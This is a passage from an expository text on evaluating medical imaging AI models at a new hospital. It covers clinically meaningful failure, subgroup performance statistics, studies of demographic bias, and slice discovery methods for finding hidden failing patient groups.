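A clinically meaningful failure is an error that would change a diagnosis, a measurement used in care, or a treatment. A team can apply this definition by counting a case as a failure if replacing the experts' outline with the model's would change a specified decision or shift a specified measurement by more than a set amount.

At hospital B, a neurologist might review a patient's treatment if the patient has more than two new lesions. The team decides whether each patient needs a review twice, once using the experts' outlines and once using the model's, and counts a failure when the decisions differ. The example patient's case is a failure because the experts outlined three new lesions and the model outlined none, despite a Dice score of 0.94. If the model finds four of a patient's six new lesions, the case is not a failure, because both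 counts are above two. If 4% of cases are failures at hospital A and 15% at hospital B, the performance gap is 11 percentage points, and the team has a list of patients to investigate.

Errors in lesion counts can cancel, just as errors in volume can. A model that misses three real lesions and marks three false ones would still give the correct count, and so reach the right decision by accident. The team should therefore also state how much a predicted lesion must overlap a real one to match it, and record as a failure any patient whose decision depends on false lesions.

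The acceptable error in a measurement should depend on how the measurement will be used. There is no standard Dice cut-off. *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* says that no threshold is universally accepted for those glands, and it treats the agreement between human experts (an average Dice of 0.84 for the parotid gland in one study) as useful context rather than a pass mark. Still, it makes little sense to fail a model for differing from one expert by less than a second expert would.

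A yes-or-no outcome carries less information per patient than a continuous score, so a team needs more patients to detect the same change and should also keep each patient's Dice score and lesion counts. But the team must define the outcome first and use the same definition at both hospitals, because every later step of the diagnosis explains the gap the team chose to measure. A team that ranks patients by Dice alone may end up investigating the ones with the smallest lesions. Writing the definition down before anyone sees hospital B's results also removes the temptation to choose a definition afterwards that makes the gap look small.

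## Comparing performance across recorded patient groups

Once hospital B has a list of the patients for whom the model fails, the team can check what those patients have in common. A subgroup is a set of patients defined by a recorded attribute, such as age, sex, ethnicity, scanner, site or stage of disease. In subgroup analysis, the team scores the model separately on each subgroup to find those where it does worse. This requires only labelled cases and their records. The difficulty is mostly statistical, because the groups people worry about are often small.

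### Running the comparison

Before seeing any results, the team should write down the attributes that define the groups and the boundaries between them, such as under 60 and 60 or over for age. Anyone who tries ten age cut-offs and keeps the one with the largest performance gap will find a gap even in random data.

PPV is a poor metric for comparing groups because, as in the earlier prevalence example, it changes with how common the disease is. *Automatic acromegaly detection using deep learning on hand images* describes a model that detects a hormonal disorder from photographs of hands. Its AUC was 0.90 at both test hospitals, but its PPV was 0.44 at one and 0.93 at the other, where the disorder was far more common, judging by the published rates.

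The team then calculates the metric for each group with a 95% interval and compares the groups, correcting for the number of comparisons. If some patients had several scans, the intervals have to allow for that, because scans of the same person are not independent. The team should also repeat the analysis on hospital A's data. If the model does equally badly with older patients at A, the weakness existed before the move to B, and it contributes to the performance gap only if older patients make up a larger share of B's patients.

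### How many patients a comparison needs

Suppose hospital B tests the model's lesion flag on 150 patients who have MS lesions. The model flags 108 of the 120 patients under 60, a sensitivity of 0.90, and 25 of the 30 patients aged 60 or over, a sensitivity of 0.83. The Wilson formula gives an interval for each:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed sensitivity, n is the number of patients with lesions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 0.66 to 0.93 for the older group and 0.83 to 0.94 for the younger group. A standard method of combining these intervals gives a range for the difference in sensitivity, from 5 percentage points in the older group's favour to 24 points against it. The model may therefore detect lesions much less reliably in older patients, or it may do equally well in both groups.

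The team would need about 400 patients with lesions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.90 and 0.83. At hospital B, where 5% of patients have lesions, that means scanning about 8,000 people aged 60 or over.

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, did a similar calculation for products that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five points for each sex, a study needs 139 male and 139 female patients with tuberculosis. Of the 21 datasets they checked, 14 probably had too few. Comparing two groups takes more patients than estimating one group's sensitivity, so with 139 in each group, a team could reliably detect only a gap of about 12 points or more.

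Splitting patients by two attributes at once makes the problem worse. If half of the 30 older patients are women, and the model flags 12 of those 15, sensitivity for older women is 0.80, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.93. Dividing them again by scanner leaves seven or eight patients in each group. Even a perfect score is uncertain in a small group. If a model finds ten cases out of ten, the Wilson interval still extends down to 0.72. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* reports 100% sensitivity for referable eye disease in every subgroup of its 1,051 patients, but interpreting that result requires knowing how many patients in each subgroup had the disease.

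Six attributes with a few groups each can easily give 20 comparisons. If the model worked equally well for every group and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each one has to reach p < 0.0025. Holm's method, which is a little less strict, tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/20, the next against 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first that fails.

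Bonferroni correction raises the required sample from 400 to about 770 patients per group. It seems sensible to apply the correction before claiming that the model fails a group. But a missed deficit can harm patients, while a false alarm means some extra checking for the team, so it also seems sensible to treat any large gap as a reason to collect more cases from that group, even if the gap isn't significant after correction.

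Published results rarely settle the matter for the hospital. Walston and colleagues found 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products, of which 77 gave both the size of the demographic groups and the model's results in them. Only eight did so for race or ethnicity. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no approved product with published results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three gave results by scanner manufacturer, and one of these found 65% of lung nodules on GE scanners and 69% on Canon ones. (To tell those two figures apart reliably, a study would need about 2,200 nodules from each manufacturer.)

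An overall score puts only a loose limit on how badly a model can do in one group. If a group makes up a share x of the patients with the disease, its sensitivity can be as low as

S_min = 1 − (1 − S_overall)/x

Walston and colleagues apply this to a chest X-ray product with an overall sensitivity of 84%. In the worst case, where every error falls on one group, sensitivity could be as low as 66% for women, who make up 47% of patients, and zero for a group that makes up 14%. These calculations use each group's share of all patients, which gives the right answer only if the disease is equally common in every group.

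### Three studies of group differences

In the best-known study of this kind, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined, totalling 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. For each group they measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with disease whom the model labelled "no finding". In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection that recorded ethnicity and insurance, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, it was higher for Hispanic women than for white women.

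The pattern did not hold in the NIH collection, where the highest rates were for men and for patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspect that small numbers explain this, since only 37 test images from patients over 80 had the "no finding" label. They left out groups of 15 or fewer. The labels are also a concern because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it was equally accurate for all groups.

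Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2021), in *Generalizability Challenges of Mortality Risk Prediction Models*, used data from 70,126 intensive care stays at 179 US hospitals to study how differences in model performance between patient groups change at a new hospital. They trained simple models to predict death at each of the ten hospitals with the most stays and tested each model at the others. The median AUC at the new hospital was 0.80. They then compared the false negative rate, the share of deaths that the model failed to predict, between Black, Hispanic and Asian patients as one group and everyone else as the other. The median gap was 9.2 points, and the middle half of results ran from 4.6 to 16.8. Which group had the higher rate depended on the pair of hospitals. A model's AUC at a new hospital was a poor guide to the size of the gap.

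Chance probably accounts for a good part of those gaps. The study summarised them as absolute values, so random differences in either direction raise the median instead of cancelling out. If 15 patients die in one group and 85 in the other, and the model's true miss rate is 25% in both, chance alone typically produces a gap of about eight points. One of the ten hospitals had only 74 minority patients, of whom perhaps three to seven died. When Singh and colleagues pooled hospitals into larger samples from four regions, the median gap fell to 4.0 points.

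In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that treats groups equally at one site will do so at another. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, varying the disease, patient attribute, training method and its settings. Several methods were designed to shrink group differences. Error rates differed most between age groups, by up to 30 percentage points. The better methods could close such gaps on MIMIC-CXR with little loss of AUC.

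The team then ran the models on X-rays from other collections. Models with a higher AUC on MIMIC-CXR also had a higher AUC on the other collections, but gaps between patient groups carried over much less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the models with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR tended to have the largest gap on the other collections, and in three more the relationship between the two gaps was positive but weak. A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's report that a model works equally well for all groups, and it has to check the model on its own patients.

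### Why a gap does not explain itself

A subgroup analysis can show which patients a model fails on, but not why. If the model does worse for older patients, the cause may be smaller lesions, a different scanner or less careful labels rather than age itself. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a model that predicts as well as the data allow will generally score differently across groups whose patients differ, so a gap doesn't prove that the model was badly trained.

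Using a single decision threshold can also create a performance gap between groups. Suppose the model gives each scan a score from 0 to 100 and flags those above 50. Among younger patients, scores average 60 for those with lesions and 40 for those without, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. The model flags 84% of those with lesions and 16% of those without. Among older patients, every score is five points lower, perhaps because their scans have less contrast. The model flags 69% of those with lesions and 7% of those without. It ranks patients equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.92. A threshold of 45 for the older group would remove the difference.

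Such an effect gives the group with more missed disease fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this pattern and took it as evidence that the models selectively underdiagnose certain groups rather than making more errors of every kind. That describes the harm fairly, but a badly placed threshold would produce the same pattern. The researchers also warn against setting a separate threshold for every group. Thresholds set on small groups are unreliable, combining attributes multiplies the number of thresholds, and the boundaries of ethnic groups are unclear. Setting a separate threshold for each scanner raises fewer of these problems.

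The team can test each explanation with data it may already have:

| Possible explanation | Test | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disease severity | Compare groups among patients with similar disease | Lesion size or disease stage |
| Scanner | Compare groups on the same scanner | Scanner records |
| Prevalence | Compare sensitivity and specificity instead of PPV | Labels for patients with and without disease |
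| Label quality | Have other experts relabel a sample from each group, without seeing the first labels | Expert time |
| Threshold | Compare AUC and the spread of scores in each group | The model's raw scores |

The test for severity works as follows. Suppose the team divides hospital B's 150 patients by the size of their largest lesion and counts how many the model flagged:

| Largest lesion | Under 60 | 60 or over |
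|---|---|---|
| Over 1 mL | 72 of 72 | 10 of 10 |
| 1 mL or less | 36 of 48 | 15 of 20 |
| All patients | 108 of 120 (0.90) | 25 of 30 (0.83) |

Within each row, the model does equally well at both ages. It misses a quarter of patients who have only small lesions, and those patients make up two thirds of the older group but only 40% of the younger one. The team should therefore investigate small lesions rather than old age. Matching, which would pair each older patient with a younger one whose lesions are of similar size, is another way to test whether lesion size explains the age gap.

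Pfohl and colleagues turn this into a general test. The team reweights all its patients so that they resemble the group in question on some chosen variable, then compares the reweighted score with the group's own. Each patient's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with the same value of that variable belongs to the group. In the example, 10 of the 82 patients with a large lesion are older, as are 20 of the 68 with only small ones. The model flagged all 82 of the first kind and 51 of the second, so the reweighted sensitivity is

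(82 × 10/82 + 51 × 20/68) / 30 = 25/30 = 0.83

This equals the older group's actual sensitivity, so lesion size accounts for the whole gap. If a difference had remained, the team would have tried another variable, such as the scanner.

The test can show that age adds nothing once lesion size is known, but the misses may still be avoidable. If hospital A's training data contained few small lesions, the model may have learned to detect them badly, and the test would give the same result. Dividing the patients further also shrinks the samples. The 15 of 20 in the table has an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, so a real age difference among patients with small lesions could easily go unnoticed.

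### An audit of eight retinal screening products

Until recently, most of the evidence on group differences came from research models. In 2025, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues audited eight commercial products, all certified in Europe as medical devices, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. The products check photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, so that human graders need to look only at the patients the software flags. The team ran all eight on images from a screening programme in north-east London. No vendor had used that programme's images for training.

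The researchers wanted the lower end of the 95% interval for proliferative retinopathy, the rarest and most serious stage, to differ by no more than one percentage point between white, Black and south Asian patients. This required a sample of about 200,000 screening visits. Of the 201,438 visits they could analyse, only 1,978 had this stage of disease.

When results were split by severity, each product's sensitivity for the two most serious stages typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups, and by up to seven when the comparison included the oldest patients. For mild retinopathy with damage near the centre of the retina, sensitivity varied by up to 16 points between age groups. Human graders disagree most about mild disease, so some of that variation may come from the labels.

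Image quality explained another part. A patient whose photographs are too poor to grade also needs to see someone, so the team calculated sensitivity with and without these patients. For the product MONA, the results were:

| Group | Including ungradable images | Excluding them |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 87.4% | 90.2% |
| 75 and over | 59.1% | 76.2% |
| White | 69.3% | 82.5% |
| South Asian | 77.9% | 84.6% |

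Excluding ungradable images reduces the gap between the youngest and oldest patients from 28 points to 14, and the gap between white and south Asian patients from nearly nine points to two. If white patients in the programme are older on average, age might explain much of their lower figure. The team could check this by comparing the two ethnic groups within each age group.

Older patients' images were also harder for people to read. In a separate comparison, human graders correctly referred 99.4% of patients under 30 with active proliferative disease but 91.7% of those aged 75 and over. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that cataracts and small pupils are the likely reason. Retraining would do little to help a model read a photograph taken through a cataract, but a hospital could send every patient with a poor image to a human grader.

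Another product, DRISTi 2.0, seems to show a threshold effect. With ungradable images excluded, it detected 91.0% of the white patients who needed referral and 83.9% of the Black patients who did. It also flagged 54.4% of white patients who did not need referral, compared with 37.8% of Black patients. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to AUCs of 0.81 and 0.82, which are practically the same despite the difference in detection rates. This is a rough calculation, and a different mix of mild and severe disease could produce a similar pattern. The product's raw scores would help show whether the threshold is the cause.

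Overall, Rudnicka and colleagues found no systematic differences in performance by ethnicity, sex or deprivation for serious disease. But only eight of the 25 vendors they invited took part, and those that expected poor results may have declined.

### Whether the recorded attributes are the right ones

The main objection to subgroup analysis is that hospitals record attributes for administrative and clinical reasons, and those attributes may have little to do with how a model fails. Walston and colleagues point out that a model does not necessarily learn the same biases as people, so the attributes researchers think to check may not be the ones that affect its output. In the MS example, age mattered only because older patients had smaller lesions. If the failures had depended on something unrecorded, such as a slight tilt of the head, they would have been spread over every age group, and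 each comparison might have looked fine. Recorded categories can also be too broad. Singh and colleagues had to combine Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, so they could have missed a failure in only one of these groups.

The objection is right about diagnosis, and finding unrecorded groups takes other methods. But a hospital can act on the attributes it records. It could have a person read the scans of every patient over 75, or switch the model off for one scanner, as soon as tomorrow. It can't write a rule for patients it can't identify. The hospital also has to answer for how it treats these recorded groups. Rudnicka and colleagues designed their audit to comply with BS 30440, a British standard for validating healthcare AI, and cite a UK government review of fairness in medical devices. Even if a hospital traced the model's failures to a subtle imaging cause, it would still have to say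 whether they mostly affected one ethnic group.

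## Finding failing groups that no one recorded

One diagnosis often covers several kinds of patient, and a model may do well on one kind and badly on another without anyone noting the difference. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification in a 2020 paper on medical imaging.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on X-rays. The standard treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air out, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show patients whom doctors are already treating. The models relied on the drain and were often wrong about patients without one, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

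A model that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax can look good overall because drains are common. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among pneumothorax cases in the CheXpert chest X-ray collection that were labelled for whether a drain was present, about half had one. Suppose a model detects 95% of cases with a drain and 60% of cases without. Its overall sensitivity is then about 78%, and splitting the patients by age, sex or scanner may not reveal why it misses the rest.

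Slice discovery methods are algorithms that search for groups like this without group labels. They look for error slices. An error slice is a coherent set of cases on which the model does worse, whether or not anyone recorded what those cases share. (It has nothing to do with the image slices of a scan.)

### What counts as an error slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues give a formal definition. Let h be the model, X an image, Y its label, and ℓ a score for which higher is better, such as 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. S is 1 for cases in the group and 0 for all others. The model underperforms on the group if

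E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε

The group's average score is lower than the average outside it by more than a margin ε. In the experiments, the score was accuracy and the margin was ten percentage points.

The inequality alone is trivial to satisfy, because accuracy is zero in a group made up of every case the model got wrong. So the group must also be coherent, meaning that its members share something a domain expert would recognise, such as the absence of a drain. Much of the disagreement about these methods comes from the difficulty of measuring coherence.

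The algorithm takes the model and a labelled dataset, and returns a set of functions that each classify cases as inside or outside a group. Eyuboglu and colleagues count the search as successful if, for every true error slice, at least one function selects mostly cases from that slice. This criterion measures only precision. A function that finds ten of the 500 patients in a failing group can pass, so a successful search may still return a small and unusual part of the group.

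### From images to a named group

Most methods begin with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each image so that images with similar content get similar lists. The numbers can come from one of the last layers of the model under investigation, or from a separate model such as CLIP, trained on images paired with captions. Because the list is usually long, the method then compresses it. Domino uses principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Olesen and colleagues instead insert an extra layer with 128 outputs into the classifier and train it on the original task, so that the compressed list keeps the information that matters for the prediction.

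Next, the method groups the compressed lists into clusters and ranks the clusters by how badly the model does on them. Olesen and colleagues rank by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the model's confidence and the true label (0 or 1), because it doesn't depend on a decision threshold. Finally, a person usually looks at the images in the worst cluster to work out what they have in common. Domino can also suggest a name for the cluster automatically, because CLIP places phrases in the same space as images. Domino averages the embeddings in the cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and searches a list of phrases for the best match.

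The clustering step differs most from ordinary data analysis. Domino uses a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several clusters and estimates the properties of each. For case i, let zᵢ be the embedding, yᵢ the expert label and ŷᵢ the model's prediction, and let Sⱼ stand for membership of cluster j. Domino looks for the clusters that maximise

L = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

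P(Sⱼ) is the share of all cases in cluster j. P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) is a bell-shaped distribution whose centre and spread are specific to the cluster, and it is high when the image looks typical of that cluster. The last two factors are the share of the cluster with this label and the share with this prediction. Multiplying the factors assumes that label, prediction and appearance are independent within a cluster. The memberships are unknown, so the algorithm starts with a guess, calculates how probable each case is under each cluster, re-estimates the clusters from those probabilities, and repeats until L stops rising.

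The formula captures errors through the combination of labels and predictions in each cluster, not through a separate error term. For example, if 90% of a cluster's labels are "lesion" and 90% of its predictions are "no lesion", most of its cases are missed lesions. Clusters of correct predictions form in the same way, and the ranking separates them from the clusters with many errors.

The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to appearance. Suppose the model has missed a lesion on one scan, and the scan could belong to either of two clusters of equal size. It looks ten times more typical of cluster A, where half the labels are "lesion" and half the predictions are "no lesion". Cluster B is the cluster of misses just described. The label and prediction favour B by (0.9 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.5), or 3.24 to 1. With γ = 1, the scan belongs to A with a probability of about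 76%. With γ = 2, the ratio of 3.24 rises to 10.5, and the two clusters are almost equally likely. With γ = 10, it exceeds 100,000, and the scan almost certainly belongs to B.

At γ = 0, the clusters depend on appearance alone and may have nothing to do with errors. At a very high γ, all the misses cluster together whatever they look like, which adds no new information. Useful values lie in between, and there is no general rule for choosing one.

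### Performance on planted groups

Researchers can't check whether a method has found the right group unless they already know which group the model fails on. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore built 1,235 test settings in which a model did badly on a known group for one of three reasons: the group was rare in the training data, a shortcut worked everywhere except in that group, or many of the group's labels were wrong. Their method, Domino, identified 36% of these groups, while earlier methods identified at most 23%.

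Some settings used chest X-rays and EEGs (recordings of electrical activity in the brain). The main measure was precision-at-10, the share of the ten most typical cases in a discovered cluster that belong to the planted group. On chest X-rays it reached 0.77 with an embedding trained on X-rays and their reports, and 0.70 with the best embedding trained on images alone. On EEGs the figures were 0.70 and 0.53.

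Those medical figures overstate how well the method would work on a real model, because they come from simulated predictions in which errors outside the planted group were random, whereas a real model fails in several ways at once. The mixture model also did worse than a much simpler method on one kind of failure, shortcuts in everyday photographs, where dividing cases into correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct rejections found the planted groups more reliably.

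### How drains explained a gap between men and women

Chest X-ray models detect some diseases better in one sex than in the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. Olesen and colleagues used slice discovery to explain this gap, which several groups had reproduced but not accounted for. They trained pneumothorax classifiers on the NIH and CheXpert collections, using one image per patient, and set aside the images that earlier annotators had checked for drains. They then clustered the cases with and without disease separately and compared the clusters where the classifiers performed best and worst.

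These clusters differed in how many images showed drains. (The paper's text reports this difference in the opposite direction from what a drain shortcut would produce, which looks like a slip.) The model's confidence scores were clearer evidence of a shortcut, because they were higher for images with a drain in both collections, in both sexes, and whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

This suggested a testable explanation for the sex gap. Among CheXpert patients without pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men had a drain but only 14.7% of the women, so a model that relies on drains would have more chances to raise false alarms in men. Olesen and colleagues found a significant difference in AUC between men and women on CheXpert test images with the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001). The difference was no longer significant when they balanced the test set so that drains were equally common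 in both sexes (p > 0.1).

That is better evidence than a list of suspicious clusters, because the prediction about the suspected feature could have failed. It doesn't prove that drains explain everything. A non-significant difference may still be real, CheXpert had only 972 cases with drain annotations, and the clusters also differed in which other diseases the patients had. Oakden-Rayner's group had already described the drain problem, so it wasn't a new finding.

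A second experiment did turn up something new. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, nobody had a suspect in advance. Olesen and colleagues looked through the best and worst clusters and noticed cables from heart monitors, so they labelled 100 images from each cluster:

| Patients | Cables in the worst cluster | Cables in the best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
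| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

One would expect this pattern if the model treated a cable as a sign of disease. Because the team searched first, they also had to label only a few hundred images for cables instead of the whole collection. But they did not repeat the balancing test for cables, so the shortcut is strongly suspected but not confirmed.

### Discovered groups against recorded ones

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) asked whether discovered groups reveal larger performance gaps than the attributes a hospital already records. They simplified Domino by leaving out the expert labels and clustering only on appearance and the model's predictions. This version can assign new patients to a cluster as soon as the model has run, but measuring accuracy within a cluster still requires labels.

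To test the method where the causes of failure were known, the researchers added two artifacts to chest X-rays: a hospital tag in one corner and bright vertical lines. Each appeared more often on images of patients with an enlarged heart, so a model could use them as shortcuts. The researchers gave the analysis information about the lines but not the tags. Comparing images with and without lines revealed some of the performance gap but missed the larger part, which the tags caused. The clusters that the method found revealed both parts.

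In the same experiment, Bissoto and colleagues set γ by tracking the accuracy gap between the best and worst clusters, along with purity, which is roughly the share of a cluster that has the cluster's most common attribute. As γ rose, the gap widened before purity began to fall. They chose the value just before purity fell sharply, which was 10 for chest X-rays and 50 for a collection of skin lesions.

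Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, the most detailed medical comparison so far. They tested a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, using images from CheXpertPlus, a version of CheXpert with unusually rich records. They fitted 15 clusters on one set of images, assigned 22,281 further images to them, and compared each cluster with all the remaining images, correcting for the number of comparisons.

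| | 15 discovered groups | 17 recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Images per group | 223–4,354 | 711–18,894 |
| Accuracy | 0.61–0.92 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10–0.98 | 0.39–0.60 |
| Groups with significantly different accuracy | 11 | 8 |

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that discovery exposes gaps that recorded attributes miss. The case is weaker than the table suggests, because the clustering, unlike the recorded groups, used the model's predictions. For example, the worst cluster, A5, has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02, so the model called nearly every image in it positive. In such a group, accuracy is nearly equal to PPV, the share of positive calls that are right.

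The model's overall sensitivity (0.47), specificity (0.94) and accuracy (0.87) imply that about 15% of the test images show an enlarged heart and that its PPV across all patients is about 0.58. The accuracy of 0.61 in A5 is therefore close to what any group of positive predictions from this model would have. Similarly, clusters made up mostly of negative predictions will have low sensitivity in any model. A comparison with groups formed from the predictions alone would show how much the images contributed.

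Other clusters are more informative. The team profiled each cluster by testing which recorded attributes were unusually common in it. The X-ray view and the presence of tubes or wires defined more clusters than age, sex or ethnicity did. One cluster, with an accuracy of 0.76, contained many patients with pacemakers, a group nobody had planned to study. After the team retrained the model to do better on that cluster, its balanced accuracy on pacemaker patients rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The improvement is encouraging, but with only 200 annotated images, it could easily be due to chance.

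Several clusters remained unexplained. Two had similar profiles but differed in accuracy by six points, and another, A6, did not strongly match any recorded attribute. Bissoto and colleagues argue that a hospital can still use an unexplained cluster by referring new patients who fall into it to a specialist. This is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't explain why the model fails on those patients.

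### Adding reports and scanner metadata

A radiologist's report and the technical data stored with an image often contain information that an image embedding captures poorly. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit added both to Domino in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (2026). They planted three failures in chest X-ray classifiers: a shortcut based on medical devices, a shortage of side-view images among the patients with disease, and wrong labels on 30% of the front-view images with findings. They repeated each experiment 100 times, with 1,000 training images and 300 test images.

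| Information used for clustering | Shortcut | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No clustering | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The figures are precision-at-10, except in the last row, which gives the share of all misclassified images that had the planted attribute. Adding more information did not reliably improve the results. Metadata did very well on the rare view because the view is itself a metadata field, so a conventional subgroup analysis would also have found it. With wrong labels, more than half of the metadata-only runs produced no usable cluster, and images alone did no better than skipping the search.

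These figures are also optimistic. In each run, Liu and colleagues produced up to five clusters and reported the one with the highest precision. They could identify it only because they had planted the failure. A hospital team looking for an unknown failure would have to examine every cluster.

Their method for naming clusters is simple and could be useful where reports exist. It lists the words that appear more often in the reports and metadata of misclassified images than in those of correctly classified images of the same class. For the device shortcut, the list included "tube" and "line". For the wrong labels on front views, it repeatedly included "portable", which is relevant because portable machines usually take front views.

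### When the failure belongs to one lesion

Most of these algorithms need a class prediction for each image, which a segmentation model doesn't provide. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement by using a loss, which can be any number that measures how badly the model did on a case. For segmentation, the loss could be one minus the Dice score.

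They also propose a measure of coherence that needs no group labels. They link each case to its k nearest neighbours in the embedding, setting qᵢⱼ to 1 if case j is one of the neighbours of case i and to 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a group S is then

MC(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ qᵢⱼ, over all pairs i, j in S

To check whether the cases in a group resemble one another, a team can count how many of each case's k nearest neighbours are also in the group, then average the counts. Suppose a team has 1,000 scans, sets k to 10, and examines a group of 50. If the group were random, the average would be about 0.5. An average of 7 would mean that the scans resemble one another, at least as the embedding represents them.

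The algorithm gives each case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises Σ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, where lᵢ is the loss. The total weight can't exceed a set share of the dataset. Raising λ favours coherence over errors, which is the opposite of raising γ in Domino. On Domino's own benchmark, this method's precision-at-10 was 0.47 for shortcuts (0.36 for Domino), 0.61 for rare groups (0.53) and 0.61 for wrong labels (0.52).

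A loss per patient is still too coarse to reveal some segmentation failures. In the MS example, suppose hospital B's experts have outlined 600 lesions in 40 patients, and the model misses 120 of them. It misses 54 (60%) of the 90 lesions that touch the cortex, the brain's outer layer, but only 66 (13%) of the other 510. If every patient has two or three lesions at the cortex, these misses raise each patient's loss only a little and no patient stands out, so clustering whole scans will not find the problem.

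*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for error slices among individual objects. These can be objects the model found, objects it missed, false detections or regions where the two outlines disagree. The method generates descriptions of possible failures instead of clustering, drawing some from a language model's general knowledge and some from captions of the dataset. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together, then scores each object from 0 to 1 on how well it fits each description.

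The last step tests whether errors become more frequent as the fit improves. The method sorts the well-fitting objects by score, slides a window along them, fits a straight line within each window, and keeps the description if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. Taking the steepest of many slopes makes false positives more likely, especially since a window may contain as few as five objects. A stricter version of the method uses rank correlation.

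The method reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73 on object detection, against 0.63 for the best alternative. The benchmark consists of everyday photographs, driving scenes and faces, with no medical images, and Zhang and colleagues removed all model errors outside their predefined groups. These conditions are very different from those of finding MS lesions on MRI. A hospital could borrow only the unit of analysis, by cutting out a small region around each lesion, recording whether the model found it, and clustering the regions. It would have to treat false lesions separately, because they have no expert outline, and account for the lack of independence between lesions from the same patient.

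### Whether people draw the right conclusion

The most serious objection to slice discovery concerns the step after the algorithm finishes, when someone looks at the cases, sees what they have in common, and concludes that the model fails on that kind of case. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often this conclusion is right.

Researchers showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students. Some groups came from Domino, some came from another method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. The students saw up to 20 images from each group and described where they thought the model underperformed. The researchers then searched for other images that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if that accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below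 the average for that type of object.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's groups led students to correct descriptions significantly more often than random errors did, and more than a quarter of the descriptions of its groups were still wrong. More worrying, coherent groups were no more likely to be described correctly. When a student's description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for the two algorithms overall. Three students examined each group, and for three quarters of the algorithms' groups they did not all agree.

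Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms cause the problem by working as designed. Suppose 400 of hospital B's scans are blurred because the patient moved, and the model fails on 40 of them. That is a 10% failure rate, the same as on sharp scans. An algorithm that favors groups of similar scans with many errors may return 20 of those 40 failures, and anyone who looks at them would wrongly conclude that blur is the cause.

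The study has limits. The students worked with images of giraffes and broccoli, and radiologists looking at X-rays might do better, or might be more confident but no more accurate. Johnson and colleagues also checked each description on only a sample of matching images, and dropped 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found too few matches. Neither limit is a reason to trust a description that nobody has checked.

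### Testing the description on a complete group

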